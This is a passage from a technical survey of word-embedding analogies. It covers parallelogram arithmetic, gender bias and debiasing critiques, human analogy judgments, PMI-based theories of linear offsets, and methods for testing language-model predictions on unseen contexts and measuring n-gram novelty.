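The results still depend on the settings. When Nissim and colleagues adapted this method to *man : doctor :: woman : ?*, the original settings gave *midwife*. A distance limit of 0.9 gave *nurse*, and 0.8 gave *doctors*. When they used the 100,000 most common words instead of 50,000, the answer was *gynecologist* at every limit they tried. *Gynecologist* ranks 51,839th in frequency, so it was just outside the original vocabulary.

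Researchers can also choose which answers to report. Nissim and colleagues re-examined a 2019 paper in which Manzini and colleagues reported the analogy "black is to criminal as caucasian is to police". Manzini and colleagues had accidentally entered the question the wrong way round, and had actually found "caucasian is to criminal as black is to police". They corrected the mistake in later versions. But when Nissim and colleagues tried to reproduce the last version with 3CosAdd, one of the reported answers ranked 7,172nd on average among the candidates.

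Tests that do not use analogies also show that word vectors contain gender stereotypes. Bolukbasi and colleagues measured how far the names of occupations lie along the direction from *he* to *she*. These positions had a rank correlation of 0.51 with people's ratings of how stereotyped the occupations are. The positions in word2vec and GloVe correlated at 0.81, so they are not specific to one training method or text. Caliskan and colleagues (2017), cited in Gonen and Goldberg's *Lipstick on a Pig* (2019), found that female names were closer to words for the arts and male names to words for science. They also found that the gender associations of occupations correlated with the shares of women and men in them.

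Gonen and Goldberg then tested Bolukbasi and colleagues' method for removing the bias. The method deletes the gender direction from the vectors of words that should be neutral, so that *nurse*, for example, is equally close to *he* and *she*. They took the 1,000 words with the strongest original bias and had a program sort the altered vectors into two groups by similarity. The groups matched the words' original gender associations 92.5% of the time, compared with 99.9% before the change. They also trained a classifier on the altered vectors of 1,000 strongly biased words, and it predicted the original gender association of 4,000 others with 88.9% accuracy.

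These tests used the most biased words, so the figures would probably be lower for ordinary ones. But they show that deleting one direction leaves most of the neighbourhoods intact. *Nurse* is still close to *receptionist* and *caregiver*. Gonen and Goldberg consider these remaining associations more dangerous than stereotyped analogies, which they call "party tricks". A program that screens job applications could learn to reject applicants because of one stereotyped word and extend this to neighbouring words, in the same way that a language model applies what it learns about cats to dogs.

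### How people complete and judge analogies

Rumelhart and Abrahamson found that people choosing among four animals usually pick the one nearest to the fourth corner of the parallelogram. In *Parallelograms revisited*, Peterson, Chen and Griffiths (2020) had people complete more than 800 analogies in their own words, with about 30 answers to each. They ranked the whole vocabulary in two ways, by similarity to the parallelogram's fourth corner and by similarity to the start word alone. When an answer's two ranks differed, similarity to the start word ranked it higher 53.9% of the time with word2vec and 56.8% with GloVe.

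That is a small advantage over the 50% expected by chance, and the parallelogram predicted the most popular answers about equally well. Peterson and colleagues also tried a slightly more complex rule, which searches near the start word if a is closer to a* than to b, and near a* otherwise. It did no better than the parallelogram with word2vec, but did better with GloVe.

A more basic problem for fixed offsets is that people's ratings of how similar two relations are can depend on which relation they see first. When participants considered *angry : smile* and then *exhausted : run*, they rated the similarity 4.76 out of 7 on average. In the opposite order, the average was 2.36. Peterson and colleagues suggest that when people start with *angry : smile*, they think that an angry person does not want to smile and an exhausted person does not want to run. When they start with *exhausted : run*,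 they may think that running causes exhaustion, which has no parallel in smiling and anger. The cosine between two offsets is the same in either order, so it cannot reproduce this difference. Order made a statistically significant difference in 75 of 500 comparisons, compared with about 25 expected by chance.

People's judgments of analogies also don't behave like distances, where two points close to a third must be fairly close to each other. People consider *nurse : patient* a good match for *mother : baby*, and *mother : baby* a good match for *frog : tadpole*, but they don't consider *nurse : patient* a good match for *frog : tadpole*. A single offset represents only one of the relations a pair can have. Peterson and colleagues leave open whether vectors that change with context could solve this.

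Liu, Marjieh and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models provide support for the parallelogram theory of analogy*, separate producing an analogy from judging it. They gave six language models, including GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek-V3.1, 846 of the problems that people had answered earlier. They then had people rate how well the models' answers and the earlier human answers preserved the relation. Answers from five of the six models were rated significantly higher than the human answers, by at most 0.18 points on a seven-point scale. This advantage came from a long tail of weak human answers. When they compared only the most common answers, no model was rated significantly higher than people.

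The more parallel the models' offsets were compared with the human ones, the larger the models' advantage in the ratings. The researchers measured this for each problem by the average GloVe cosine between the two offsets. The standardised coefficient was about 0.2, meaning that an increase of one standard deviation in the difference between the models' and human cosines went with an increase of about 0.2 standard deviations in the models' advantage. Similarity to the start word had a slightly negative coefficient. The same pattern held for the most common answers, although neither the models' answers nor the human ones were better on average.

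Similarity to the start word still predicted the full range of answers from both models and people better than the parallelogram did. This partly depends on the measure, because a few answers that the parallelogram ranked extremely low account for much of its poor average. Among the top 32 candidates for each problem, the parallelogram recovered more of the human answers than similarity did.

People may therefore often produce an answer by thinking of something related to the start word, yet prefer answers that preserve the relation. But parallelograms explain only a small part of those preferences. Individual ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the cosine of the offsets, which accounts for less than 4% of the variation. The results also don't show that the models solved the problems by vector arithmetic. Offsets in the models' own hidden states predicted the ratings much worse than offsets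 in GloVe did.

### Reporting an analogy result

A report that uses analogies as evidence about word vectors should include:

1. The score with the question words excluded and with them allowed, and how often the method returns the start word.
2. The score of the start word's nearest neighbour, and of a* plus the start word without subtracting a.
3. The score on the reversed questions, with a note on relations that have several correct answers in one direction.
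4. A separate result for each relation, as well as the total.
5. The average cosine between the offsets, for true pairs and for shuffled ones, together with the PCS.
6. The scoring rule, the size of the vocabulary, any distance limit and whether the vectors have length 1. Schluter found that GloVe's score with 50 dimensions fell from 46.2% to 20.6% without this rescaling.
7. The top five or ten answers to any question reported as an example, and the reason for choosing that question.
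8. For questions about bias, the answer that unbiased vectors would give, and whether the method is able to return it.

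## Why equal relations give equal vector differences

Word2vec and GloVe learn from words that occur near each other, and nobody trains them to solve analogies. Pennington and colleagues suggested a reason why offsets might match anyway when they introduced GloVe. For every word x in the vocabulary,

p(x | king) / p(x | queen) ≈ p(x | man) / p(x | woman)

where p(x | king) is the probability that a word near *king* is x. Most later theories either start from this ratio condition or try to explain it. Lee (2015), in *On the Linear Algebraic Structure of Distributed Word Representations*, gives *sleep*, *the* and *food* as words for which both ratios are about 1. They move away from 1 for words that are not neutral between the sexes. Both should be above 1 for *he* and *Henry*, and below 1 for *she*, *dress* and *Elizabeth*.

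### From equal ratios to equal differences

Suppose *he* makes up 2% of the words near *king*, 0.5% near *queen*, 4% near *man* and 1% near *woman*. Both ratios are 4, but the differences are 1.5 and 3 percentage points. Logarithms turn the equal ratios into equal differences, because ln 2% − ln 0.5% and ln 4% − ln 1% are both ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Dividing every probability by p(x) first leaves the ratios unchanged and gives the condition in terms of PMI:

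PMI(x, king) − PMI(x, queen) = PMI(x, man) − PMI(x, woman)

A long vector that lists a word's PMI with every x therefore has equal offsets, number by number. Short vectors need one more step. If the dot product of a word vector with the context vector of x is PMI − ln k, as in Levy and Goldberg's formula for skip-gram, the ln k terms cancel, and

(context vector of x) · (king − queen − man + woman) = 0

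for every x. The context vectors normally point in enough different directions to span the whole space, and only the zero vector is at a right angle to all of them. So king − queen = man − woman. Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, give this proof, which also works in reverse, so equal offsets imply the ratio condition.

The proof doesn't explain why the ratios should match, and it assumes that the vectors reproduce PMI exactly. Arora, Li and colleagues (2015), in *RAND-WALK*, found an average error of 17% when they fitted short vectors to PMI. Solving an analogy combines six such dot products, and the gap between the best and second-best answers is usually smaller than the error, so the arithmetic ought to fail.

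### How errors can cancel

Arora and colleagues approached the second question with a model of how text comes about. A vector c of length 1 represents the current topic and moves slowly as the text goes on. At each step, the probability of a word with vector w is proportional to e^(c · w), so words that point towards the current topic are more likely. The main assumption is that the word vectors spread about evenly in all directions. The sum of e^(c · w) over the vocabulary, which turns these values into probabilities, is then nearly the same number Z for every topic. Averaging over all topics gives

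ln p(w) ≈ |w|² / 2d − ln Z

ln p(w, w′) ≈ |w + w′|² / 2d − 2 ln Z

where d is the number of dimensions. Since |w + w′|² = |w|² + |w′|² + 2(w · w′), subtracting the first formula for each of the two words from the second leaves

PMI(w, w′) ≈ (w · w′) / d

Unlike Levy and Goldberg's derivation, this one also covers vectors with few dimensions.

The ratio condition now supplies one equation for every word x in the vocabulary:

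x · (king − queen) / d = (a value shared by all male–female pairs) + error

The experiments used a vocabulary of 68,430 words and vectors with 300 dimensions, which gives 68,430 equations for the 300 unknown numbers in the offset. Errors unrelated to the word vectors largely cancel, as they do when someone fits a straight line to thousands of points. The relative error shrinks by a factor of roughly √(d/n), where d is the number of dimensions and n is the size of the vocabulary. Here that factor is about one fifteenth. Low-dimensional vectors should therefore do better at analogies than very high-dimensional ones. Arora and colleagues reject the usual explanation, that smaller models generalise better, because the training does not involve analogies.

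They also checked the assumption on vectors trained on 3 billion words of Wikipedia. For 1,000 random topic directions, the sum mostly stayed within 10% of its average. But Ethayarajh and colleagues cite experiments in which skip-gram vectors were not evenly spread. In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings* (2025), Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues object that evenly spread vectors would make all the main patterns in the PMI table equally strong. In real text, their strengths vary widely, and the strongest ones correspond to recognisable meanings. A weaker form of the noise argument may survive, since it only requires that no direction be much weaker than average, but it would still assume the ratio condition.

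### Equal shifted PMI

Ethayarajh and colleagues also looked for a condition on the word pairs themselves. Their measure, co-occurrence shifted PMI, is

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + ln p(x, y)

which is the same as ln [p(x | y) × p(y | x)]. They assume that the vectors reproduce PMI exactly, that each word's context vector is a scaled copy of its word vector, and that all words are equally likely to occur near themselves. The squared distance between two word vectors then falls in a straight line as their csPMI rises.

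If *Paris* and *France* have the same csPMI as *Berlin* and *Germany*, the two offsets are equally long. For the four points to form a parallelogram, *Paris* and *Berlin* must also have the same csPMI as *France* and *Germany*, and all four points must lie in one plane. These conditions are not quite sufficient, although Ethayarajh and colleagues present them as such. For example, the offset from (−2, 0) to (1, 1) is (3, 1) and the offset from (−1, 1) to (2, 0) is (3, −1), even though these four points meet all the conditions. The proof from the ratio condition is unaffected because it doesn't assume that these conditions are sufficient.

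Across the 14 relations in the Google set, accuracy was lower where csPMI varied more between word pairs, with a correlation of −0.70. For capitals of well-known countries, the variance was 0.35 and accuracy was 95.4%, while for currencies the variance was 4.0 and accuracy was 9.2%. Much of this pattern could be due to rarity, because pairs that seldom occur together have both unstable csPMI and poorly fitted vectors. A country and its currency occurred together a median of 19 times in Wikipedia, compared with about 3,400 times for a well-known country and its capital. The standard test used to measure accuracy also favours answers close to the start word.

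### Paraphrases

Allen and Hospedales (2019), in *Analogies Explained*, wanted to avoid assumptions about how the vectors spread. They start from paraphrases, where one set of words paraphrases another if the same words tend to occur around both. *King* might paraphrase *man* and *royal* together, for example. The analogy requires *man* and *queen* together to paraphrase *woman* and *king* together:

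p(x | man, queen) ≈ p(x | woman, king) for every x

If *man* and *queen* occur independently of each other, both in general and near x, then

ln [p(x | man, queen) / p(x)] = PMI(x, man) + PMI(x, queen)

and the same goes for *woman* and *king*. The two sums of PMI are then about equal, and moving *man* to the other side gives king − man + woman ≈ queen.

Allen and Hospedales add an error term for an imperfect paraphrase, and others for the dependence between the words in each pair, since real words are not independent. The dependence errors partly cancel if *man* and *queen* depend on each other about as much as *woman* and *king* do. The theory also assumes that compressing the long PMI vectors roughly preserves sums, and that the text is large enough to estimate the probabilities.

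With its error terms included, the equation holds for any four words, even unrelated ones. It explains analogies only if the paraphrase error is small for real analogies. Fournier and Dunbar tested this on 100 million characters of Wikipedia. Only 16% of the word pairs that the BATS analogies require, such as *king* with *woman*, occurred in the same five-word window. Vectors trained on that text with that window still got normal scores on BATS.

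For the pairs that did occur, the paraphrase error was smaller than the dependence errors, but still too large to single out the pair that the theory predicts. Fournier and Dunbar took the first pair of each analogy and ranked about 100 million possible pairs by how well they paraphrased it. The predicted pair had an average rank between 727,000 and 52 million, depending on the relation. A larger text would make more of the terms measurable, but word2vec had learned to solve the analogies from the small text, which lacked most of the evidence that the theory relies on.

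### Words as lists of attributes

Korchinski and colleagues offer a reason for the ratio condition. They describe each word by a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal, female or plural, and assume that each attribute affects co-occurrence independently of the others. In the simplest case, where both values of an attribute are equally common, two words that share a value occur together 1 + s times as often as they otherwise would, and two words that differ occur together 1 − s times as often, where the strength s is between 0 and 1.

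In an example with two attributes, royalty has s = 0.6 and gender has s = 0.3. *King* and *queen* are both royal but differ in gender, so they occur together 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 times as often as chance predicts. *King* and *woman* differ in both attributes, which gives 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. The ratio condition holds exactly because replacing *queen* with *king*, or *woman* with *man*, changes only the gender factor. For every male word x, p(x | king) / p(x | queen) and p(x | man) / p(x | woman) are both 1.3/0.7 ≈ 1.86.

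The vectors come from taking logarithms, which turn the product of factors into a sum. Write the two values of an attribute as +1 and −1, and let a and b be the values for the two words. The logarithm of the factor is

½ ln(1 − s²) + γab, where γ = ½ ln [(1 + s) / (1 − s)]

This equals ln(1 + s) when a and b agree and ln(1 − s) when they differ. For royalty, γ is ½ ln(1.6/0.4) ≈ 0.69, and for gender it is ½ ln(1.3/0.7) ≈ 0.31. The PMI of two words is therefore

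PMI = −0.27 + 0.69 × (product of royalty values) + 0.31 × (product of gender values)

Apart from the constant, this is a dot product of two short vectors. Each word gets +√0.69 or −√0.69 for royalty and +√0.31 or −√0.31 for gender:

| Word | Royalty | Gender |
|---|---|---|
| *queen* | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| *king* | 0.83 | −0.56 |
| *woman* | −0.83 | 0.56 |
| *man* | −0.83 | −0.56 |

King − man + woman is (0.83, 0.56), the vector for *queen*. As a check on the formula, the dot product of *king* and *queen* is 0.69 − 0.31 = 0.38, and adding −0.27 gives 0.11, which is ln 1.12.

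The constant is the same for every pair of words, so it cancels from every comparison. If one value of an attribute is rarer than the other, as royalty surely is, the formula gains terms that each depend on a single word, and the parallelogram remains exact. Korchinski and colleagues also worked out a version with a third, neutral value for words that don't express an attribute. Most words, for example, have no gender. Neutral words add a pattern to the table but don't change the direction between the two opposite values.

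### Logarithms and dimensions

The same four words show why PMI is better for analogies than the raw ratios of co-occurrence to chance. The table lists what happens to a word's co-occurrence with each context word when its gender changes:

| Context word | Ratio, *queen* minus *king* | Ratio, *woman* minus *man* | PMI, *queen* minus *king* | PMI, *woman* minus *man* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *queen* | 0.96 | 0.24 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
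| *king* | −0.96 | −0.24 | −0.62 | −0.62 |
| *woman* | 0.24 | 0.96 | 0.62 | 0.62 |
| *man* | −0.24 | −0.96 | −0.62 | −0.62 |

The two PMI offsets are identical, but the two ratio offsets have a cosine of only 0.47. In a table of ratios, gender makes a larger difference between two royal words because the royalty factor multiplies it.

This effect appears in the table of ratios as an extra pattern that separates *queen* and *man* from *king* and *woman*. Its relative strength is the product of the two attributes' strengths, 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.18, which is less than gender's 0.3. Vectors with few dimensions leave it out, so they can still form parallelograms. With many attributes, however, a combination can be stronger than a single attribute. Two attributes with strengths 0.8 and 0.7 have a combination with a strength of 0.56, so the vectors will represent it before a single attribute with a strength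 of 0.3. Increasing the dimensions then adds both useful attributes and harmful combinations. PMI has no such combinations in this model.

The number of dimensions determines which attributes a PMI vector can express. With one dimension, the vectors in the example encode only royalty, so *king* and *queen* are both 0.83. A second dimension adds gender, which separates them. Once every attribute has a dimension, further dimensions add nothing in the ideal model and mostly noise in a realistic one. Using Wikipedia text and a vocabulary of 10,000 words, Korchinski and colleagues found that logarithms gave higher accuracy than raw ratios, and that accuracy levelled off as the number of dimensions increased.

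Real vocabularies also lack words for most combinations of attributes. The researchers therefore kept only a random 15% of the 4,096 combinations that twelve attributes allow, and they also added noise to the counts. Dropping the other combinations removed about 98% of the table, but accuracy was still very high with 12 or more dimensions.

### Deleting the pairs

Word vectors can capture the relation between *king* and *queen* without sentences that contain both words. In 2020, in experiments that Korchinski and colleagues cite, Chiang and colleagues removed the sentences in which both words of a pair occur. *King* − *queen* + *woman* still led to *man*, even when they did this for every pair in the relation.

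In the attribute model, the evidence for a word's gender is spread over its co-occurrence with the entire vocabulary. Suppose the vocabulary has 4,096 words, each with exactly one partner that differs from it only in gender. Deleting these pairs changes one cell out of 4,096 in each row of the table. The gender pattern has a strength of 0.31 × 4,096 ≈ 1,270. If every deleted cell changes by 1, the deletion can shift that strength by at most √4,096 = 64. The gap widens as the vocabulary grows, because the strength grows in proportion to the number of words, while the limit on the shift grows only with the square root of that number.

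Korchinski and colleagues repeated the deletion on their Wikipedia table by setting the cells for the tested pairs to zero, and accuracy hardly fell. With too many dimensions, the vectors start to reproduce those zeros too, and analogy accuracy eventually falls.

These results support the attribute model over the two theories that depend on particular word pairs. If *king* and *queen* never occur together, their csPMI is minus infinity, which no finite vectors can reproduce, so Ethayarajh and colleagues' theorem does not apply. The paraphrase theory has a similar problem if *king* and *woman* never occur together. Arora and colleagues' account is less affected because, like the attribute model, it estimates an offset from the whole vocabulary.

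### Relations without a shared offset

The attribute model predicts perfect parallelograms, but real offsets are far from parallel. Even for inflection, the average cosine between offsets in word2vec is about 0.3. If each offset is a shared part plus an unrelated deviation, the shared part accounts for only about 30% of its squared length. In the model, the rest is noise, but some of it must come from attributes that do not act independently.

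Korchinski and colleagues acknowledge that words with several senses, such as *bank*, do not fit a single list of attributes. Ethayarajh and colleagues give the example *open : closed :: high : low*, which makes sense to people but is unlikely to work with vectors because all four words have many senses and the co-occurrence counts combine them.

**Hierarchies.** A bird is an animal and a flower is a plant, but these offsets need not be similar. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, used WordNet, a database that arranges words in a tree from general to specific. They found that words occur together less often the farther apart they are in the tree, roughly following

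f(distance) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × distance)

for a small tree of organisms. If dot products between vectors follow this curve, the strongest pattern that divides the branches separates plants from animals. Weaker ones separate birds from fish and flowers from trees. The direction that separates birds from fish is of no use for plants.

The curve also gives the angle between the two "is a" offsets. *Animal* and *plant* are two steps apart, *animal* and *flower* three, and *bird* and *flower* four, so the dot product of animal − bird and plant − flower is f(2) − 2f(3) + f(4). Dividing by the squared length of an offset, 2f(0) − 2f(1), gives a cosine of just 0.03. Nava and Wyart, who left out words with several senses, found the predicted coarse-to-fine structure in word2vec and in the language model Gemma 2B, well above what shuffled words would give.

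**Months.** "The next month" cannot have a fixed offset, for the same reason as "opposite". Adding the offset twelve times would have to lead from January back to January, which is possible only if the offset is zero. The month vectors form a circle instead. Karkada and colleagues derive this circle from how often two months occur together in text, which depends only on how far apart they are in the year.

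In a table with this property, each row is the row above it shifted by one month, and the main patterns of such a table are always waves. The strongest is a wave that repeats once a year, which supplies two coordinates for each month:

(cos θ, sin θ), where θ rises by 30° a month

The dot product of two months' vectors is then cos θ₁ cos θ₂ + sin θ₁ sin θ₂ = cos(θ₁ − θ₂), which depends only on the time between them, as required. Higher-frequency waves add smaller variations in further dimensions.

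Vector arithmetic fails on this circle. Suppose January is at (1, 0), February at (0.87, 0.5) and July at (−1, 0). For *January : February :: July : ?*, the arithmetic gives (−1.13, 0.5). The nearest month to that point is June, at (−0.87, 0.5), not the correct answer, August, at (−0.87, −0.5). The same offset moves forward through the year in winter and backward in summer. Rotating any month's vector by 30° would give the next month.

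**Years.** Historical years also occur together less often the farther apart they are, but they don't repeat, so their vectors form an open curve. The direction from one year to the next changes along the curve, so an offset from one century may not fit another. A weighted sum of the coordinates can still recover the date approximately, and using more coordinates makes the estimate more accurate. Karkada and colleagues found the same circle for months and curve for years inside large language models. When a prompt made clear that *May* meant the month, the arrangement of the month vectors became more circular in later layers, an effect their theory doesn't cover.

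### From analogies to predictions

Equal offsets could help a language model in a context that never occurred in its training text. Suppose that text never contained *queen* followed later in the sentence by *her*, and the model has to complete "The queen raised ... hand" with *her* or *his*. The softmax denominator is the same for both words, so it cancels from their ratio:

ln [P(her) / P(his)] = score of *her* − score of *his*

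This logarithm is called the log-odds. If the output layer is linear, each score is a dot product with the context vector plus a constant, so the log-odds also have this form. When the vectors satisfy queen = king + woman − man, their log-odds must satisfy the same equation. The constant doesn't affect this because it is added twice and subtracted once on the right side, leaving one constant, as on the left.

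| Word in the sentence | Log-odds of *her* over *his* | Probability of *her* |
|---|---|---|
| *king* | −2.5 | 0.08 |
| *woman* | 3 | 0.95 |
| *man* | −3 | 0.05 |
| *queen*, from the other three | −2.5 + 3 + 3 = 3.5 | 0.97 |

The probabilities are for a choice between these two words only. An n-gram model with no such sequence in its counts would have to shorten the context until *queen* dropped out. Relying only on how close the words are could give a worse prediction, because *king* is one of the closest words to *queen*, and a model that carried over what it had learned about *king* would give *her* a probability of 0.08. To predict the right word, the model has to use both what *king* and *queen* share and the direction in which they differ.

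When the model makes the prediction, it uses its own vector for *queen* rather than calculating king + woman − man, so training must already have put that vector in the right place. The training text must therefore contain *queen* in other contexts that show that a queen is female, such as near *she*, *husband* or *Elizabeth*. If *queen* never occurred, its vector would still be random and the equation would not hold.

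The sequence must also be absent from the training data by accident. If *queen* occurred thousands of times in sentences that went on to use *his*, training would move its vector or the output weights to fit them. And the equation has to hold for the vector that enters the output layer. Word vectors contribute directly to the scores in a model without a hidden layer, but a transformer first passes them through many nonlinear layers, and offsets that are parallel in the input table may not be parallel after those layers.

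The parallelogram does not have to be exact, however. Only errors along the direction that separates *her* from *his* affect this choice. If *queen* is far from the fourth corner in directions related to music or chess, the log-odds are still 3.5. *His* would become more likely only if an error along the relevant direction lowered the log-odds by more than 3.5.

The deletion experiments provide some evidence that vectors can fill in missing combinations like this. When Karkada and colleagues removed all co-occurrence between months from a table of 25,000 words and made vectors with 1,000 dimensions, the dot products between the months closely matched the deleted values. This result is about pairs of words, though, and a language model has to predict from whole sequences.

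Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate how far partly parallel offsets help. In their example, a classifier learns to distinguish squares from circles using red shapes only and then has to classify blue ones. Its error rate on the blue shapes is about

Φ(−r × cosine)

where the cosine is between the square–circle offsets for the two colours, and Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The number r measures how clearly the blue shapes differ: it is half the length of their offset divided by the spread of their scores. With r = 2, parallel offsets give an error rate of 2%, a cosine of 0.3 gives 27%, and offsets at a right angle give 50%, which is chance. In one of their experiments, the cosine rose and fell during training and levelled off well below 1.

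A language model can do better than this because it learns the difference between *her* and *his* from many pairs of words. As with 3CosAvg, unrelated deviations average out and leave the shared direction. If offsets have a cosine of 0.3 with each other, each has a cosine of √0.3 ≈ 0.55 with the shared direction, so using that direction would cut the error rate from 27% to about 14%.

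## Testing predictions on contexts absent from the training text

The example of "The queen raised ... hand" assumed that *her* never followed *queen* in the training text. With a real model, researchers have to check this, because a correct prediction can come from a training sentence with the same words in the same order rather than from transfer between similar words.

### New combinations, rare words and new words

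A model can fail on new text for different reasons, and a test has to distinguish them. The sequence *the old brown dog sleeps* may be new even though each of its words occurred thousands of times. The model then has a good vector for every word and only needs to combine these vectors. Bengio and colleagues' argument about cats and dogs concerns this case.

Rare words pose a different problem from unseen combinations of familiar words. If *axolotl* occurred five times in the training text, its vector is probably still close to its random starting values. Suppose each occurrence moves a vector 1% of the remaining distance to its best position. The vector has then covered about 5% of the original distance after five occurrences, and about 95% after 300. A bad prediction after *axolotl* is therefore weak evidence that the model can't combine familiar words.

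A word that never occurred has no vector at all in word2vec, GloVe or the 2003 network. Bengio and colleagues proposed starting it off with a weighted average of the vectors of the words that the network expected in its place:

vector of the new word = P(word 1 | context) × vector of word 1 + P(word 2 | context) × vector of word 2 + ...

Suppose the network assigns probability 0.6 to *cat*, 0.35 to *dog* and 0.05 to *Tuesday*, and their vectors are (1.0, 0.2), (0.9, 0.3) and (−0.8, 0.9). The new word gets the probability-weighted average of these vectors, (0.875, 0.27), which is close to the vectors of *cat* and *dog*, and the network can use it to predict the next word. But the average depends only on the words before the new one, so *ferret* and *poodle* would get the same vector in the same place.

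FastText, a successor to word2vec from Facebook's AI researchers, uses spelling instead. It marks the beginning and end of each word, learns a vector for every piece of three to six characters, and adds up the vectors of a word's pieces (plus one for the whole word, if it occurred in training). Spelling is a much better guide to a new word's grammar than to its meaning. The made-up verb *zooping*, for example, has 22 pieces. One is *ing* followed by the end of a word, which also occurs in *trying* and *walking*, so the new vector shares a component with theirs. Another is *zoo*, which pulls the vector towards animals even though the shared spelling is a coincidence.

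Current language models split text into subword tokens. Byte-pair encoding, a common way to create these tokens, starts from single characters or bytes and repeatedly merges the most frequent neighbouring pair into a new token. After enough merges, *dog* is one token, while *zooping* might remain *zo*, *op* and *ing*. FastText adds the vectors for a word's pieces together, but a transformer receives the pieces in order and can combine their meanings in its layers. A model can also form new words from its tokens. McCoy, Smolensky and colleagues found in *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) that GPT-2 coined words absent from its training text, such as *Swissified* and *IKEA-ness*. Models still have trouble with rare tokens and with words whose pieces don't indicate their meaning.

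### Scoring unseen contexts separately

To test a model on new combinations of known words, a researcher can take these steps:

1. Index the whole training text, for example with a suffix array like infini-gram's.
2. At each position in the test text, look up the last n words before the word to be predicted, and keep the positions where that sequence never occurs in training.
3. Train a well-smoothed count model on the same training text, and calculate both models' perplexity on the kept positions alone.
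4. Repeat this for several values of n.

The third step matters because perplexity over the whole text can hide a large difference between models on unseen contexts. Suppose 10% of the test positions have unseen contexts, where the count model has a perplexity of 2,000 and the neural model 200, and both models have a perplexity of 40 on the other 90%. Their overall perplexities are then 59 and 47. A neural model with a perplexity of 31 in familiar contexts and 2,000 in unseen ones, the same as the count model, would also score 47 overall.

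The choice of n determines how hard the test is. In *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) indexed the 334 billion tokens of the Pile and checked which token sequences from later Reddit posts and scientific texts appeared in it. Only 5% of the two-token sequences were new, compared with 98% of the ten-token sequences. With n = 10, nearly every context in a new text therefore counts as unseen, including many in which only the earliest word is unusual. A count model can drop that word with little loss. With n = 2, the model can use at most one preceding word, so the advantage of word similarity should be easiest to detect.

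Merrill and colleagues also tested Pythia-12B, a language model with 12 billion parameters trained on the Pile. They took positions where the preceding tokens had occurred together in the training text and divided them by whether the correct next token had ever followed. For sequences longer than ten tokens, the model's loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave the correct token) was about 50% lower if the complete sequence had occurred. Memory of exact sequences may not explain all of this difference, because a token that has never followed a familiar context is often surprising, and a model without such memory would probably predict it poorly too. The test also covers only new continuations of contexts in the training text, not predictions in unseen contexts.

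### Withholding word pairs

A search of the training text shows whether a sequence occurred, but not which sentences led the model to predict it. A controlled experiment can come closer to showing this by removing chosen word pairs before training. To test *dog* and *sleeps*, a researcher deletes every sentence that contains both words and trains a model on the rest. For comparison, the researcher trains a second model from the same starting weights, after removing the same number of other sentences about dogs and about sleeping. Both models then choose between *sleeps* and an equally common but unsuitable verb after *dog*, much as Dagan and colleagues' models chose between verbs of similar frequency.

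If the first model prefers *sleeps* after *dog* nearly as strongly as the second, it did not need to see *dog sleeps* in training. Training a third model on text that also lacks *cat sleeps*, *horse sleeps* and the same pair for every other animal would test whether the first model relied on similar words instead. If the third model's preference for *sleeps* is much weaker, the first model relied on what it learned about other animals. If not, the evidence must have come from elsewhere, perhaps from sentences in which dogs wake up or lie in baskets.

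The deletion must also cover *slept*, *sleeping* and *dogs*, or the model can learn the pair from other forms of the same words. Training a separate model for each pair would be expensive, but a researcher can withhold hundreds of unrelated pairs in one run. Korchinski and colleagues did something similar on a small scale, and their deletions barely affected analogies. But they made those deletions in a table of co-occurrence counts and did not test next-word prediction.

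### False matches and missed matches

An exact search treats two passages as different if a single word differs. The Wikipedia collection WikiText-103 has 159 articles about individual years of the Boat Race, a rowing competition, and many of their sentences are nearly identical. A test article about another year would contain many sequences that are new only because of a date or a name. A model could predict most of the words by repeating the wording those articles share.

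Removing near-duplicates reduces this problem. In *Bigger Model or Bigger Table?*, Kocur (2026) used 6.7 billion tokens of Polish printed before 1918, where reprints are a particular concern. Kocur removed near-identical documents and moved a test document to the training set if at least half of its five-word sequences occurred there. After these steps, 11% of the 13-token sequences in the test passages still occurred in the training text.

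Tokenisation can also hide a match, because many tokenisers give *Apple* and *apple* with a space before it different numbers, and a search by token number treats them as unrelated. Cheng, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup*, merged such variants by ignoring capital letters and similar differences, which reduced a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 23%. Researchers testing for novelty can merge variants in the same way before they search.

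The index also has to match the text the model was trained on. If it leaves out a later stage of training, it will mark contexts that appeared only in that stage as unseen. It will also mark some new contexts as seen when a training run covers only part of the indexed collection. Kocur's models were trained on about a fifth of their indexed collection, so some sequences with a match in the index were still new to them.

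### How new is generated text?

The same kind of search can show whether a model copies its training text when it writes. McCoy and colleagues had several models continue 1,000 prompts each and compared their continuations with the human ones. Merrill and colleagues did a similar analysis with Pythia.

| Training text and length of sequence | New in human text | New in the models' text |
|---|---|---|
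| WikiText-103, two words | 6% | 2% to 3% |
| WikiText-103, three words | 31% | 17% to 22% |
| The Pile, two tokens | 5% | 8% |
| The Pile, ten tokens | 98% | 93% |

Most of the longer sequences are new in both studies, so the models are not simply joining long copied passages. But the studies disagree about how models compare with people. McCoy and colleagues found that model text was less novel than human text for short sequences and more novel for sequences of over six words. Merrill and colleagues found the reverse, with model text slightly more novel up to four tokens and less novel beyond that.

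Merrill and colleagues suggest that the size of the models and training texts may explain this. Two differences in method probably matter too. McCoy and colleagues took their human text from the same collections as the training text. When Merrill and colleagues did this with the Pile, Pythia's text also appeared more original than the human text at every sequence length, because 25% of the human documents shared a sequence of at least 50 tokens with the training text, so they switched to later texts. McCoy and colleagues also sampled only from the 40 most probable next words, which excludes many unusual combinations, whereas Merrill and colleagues sampled from the full range. When Merrill and colleagues lowered the sampling temperature to 0.5, which makes Pythia favour probable tokens more strongly, the share of new ten-token sequences fell from 93% to 71%.

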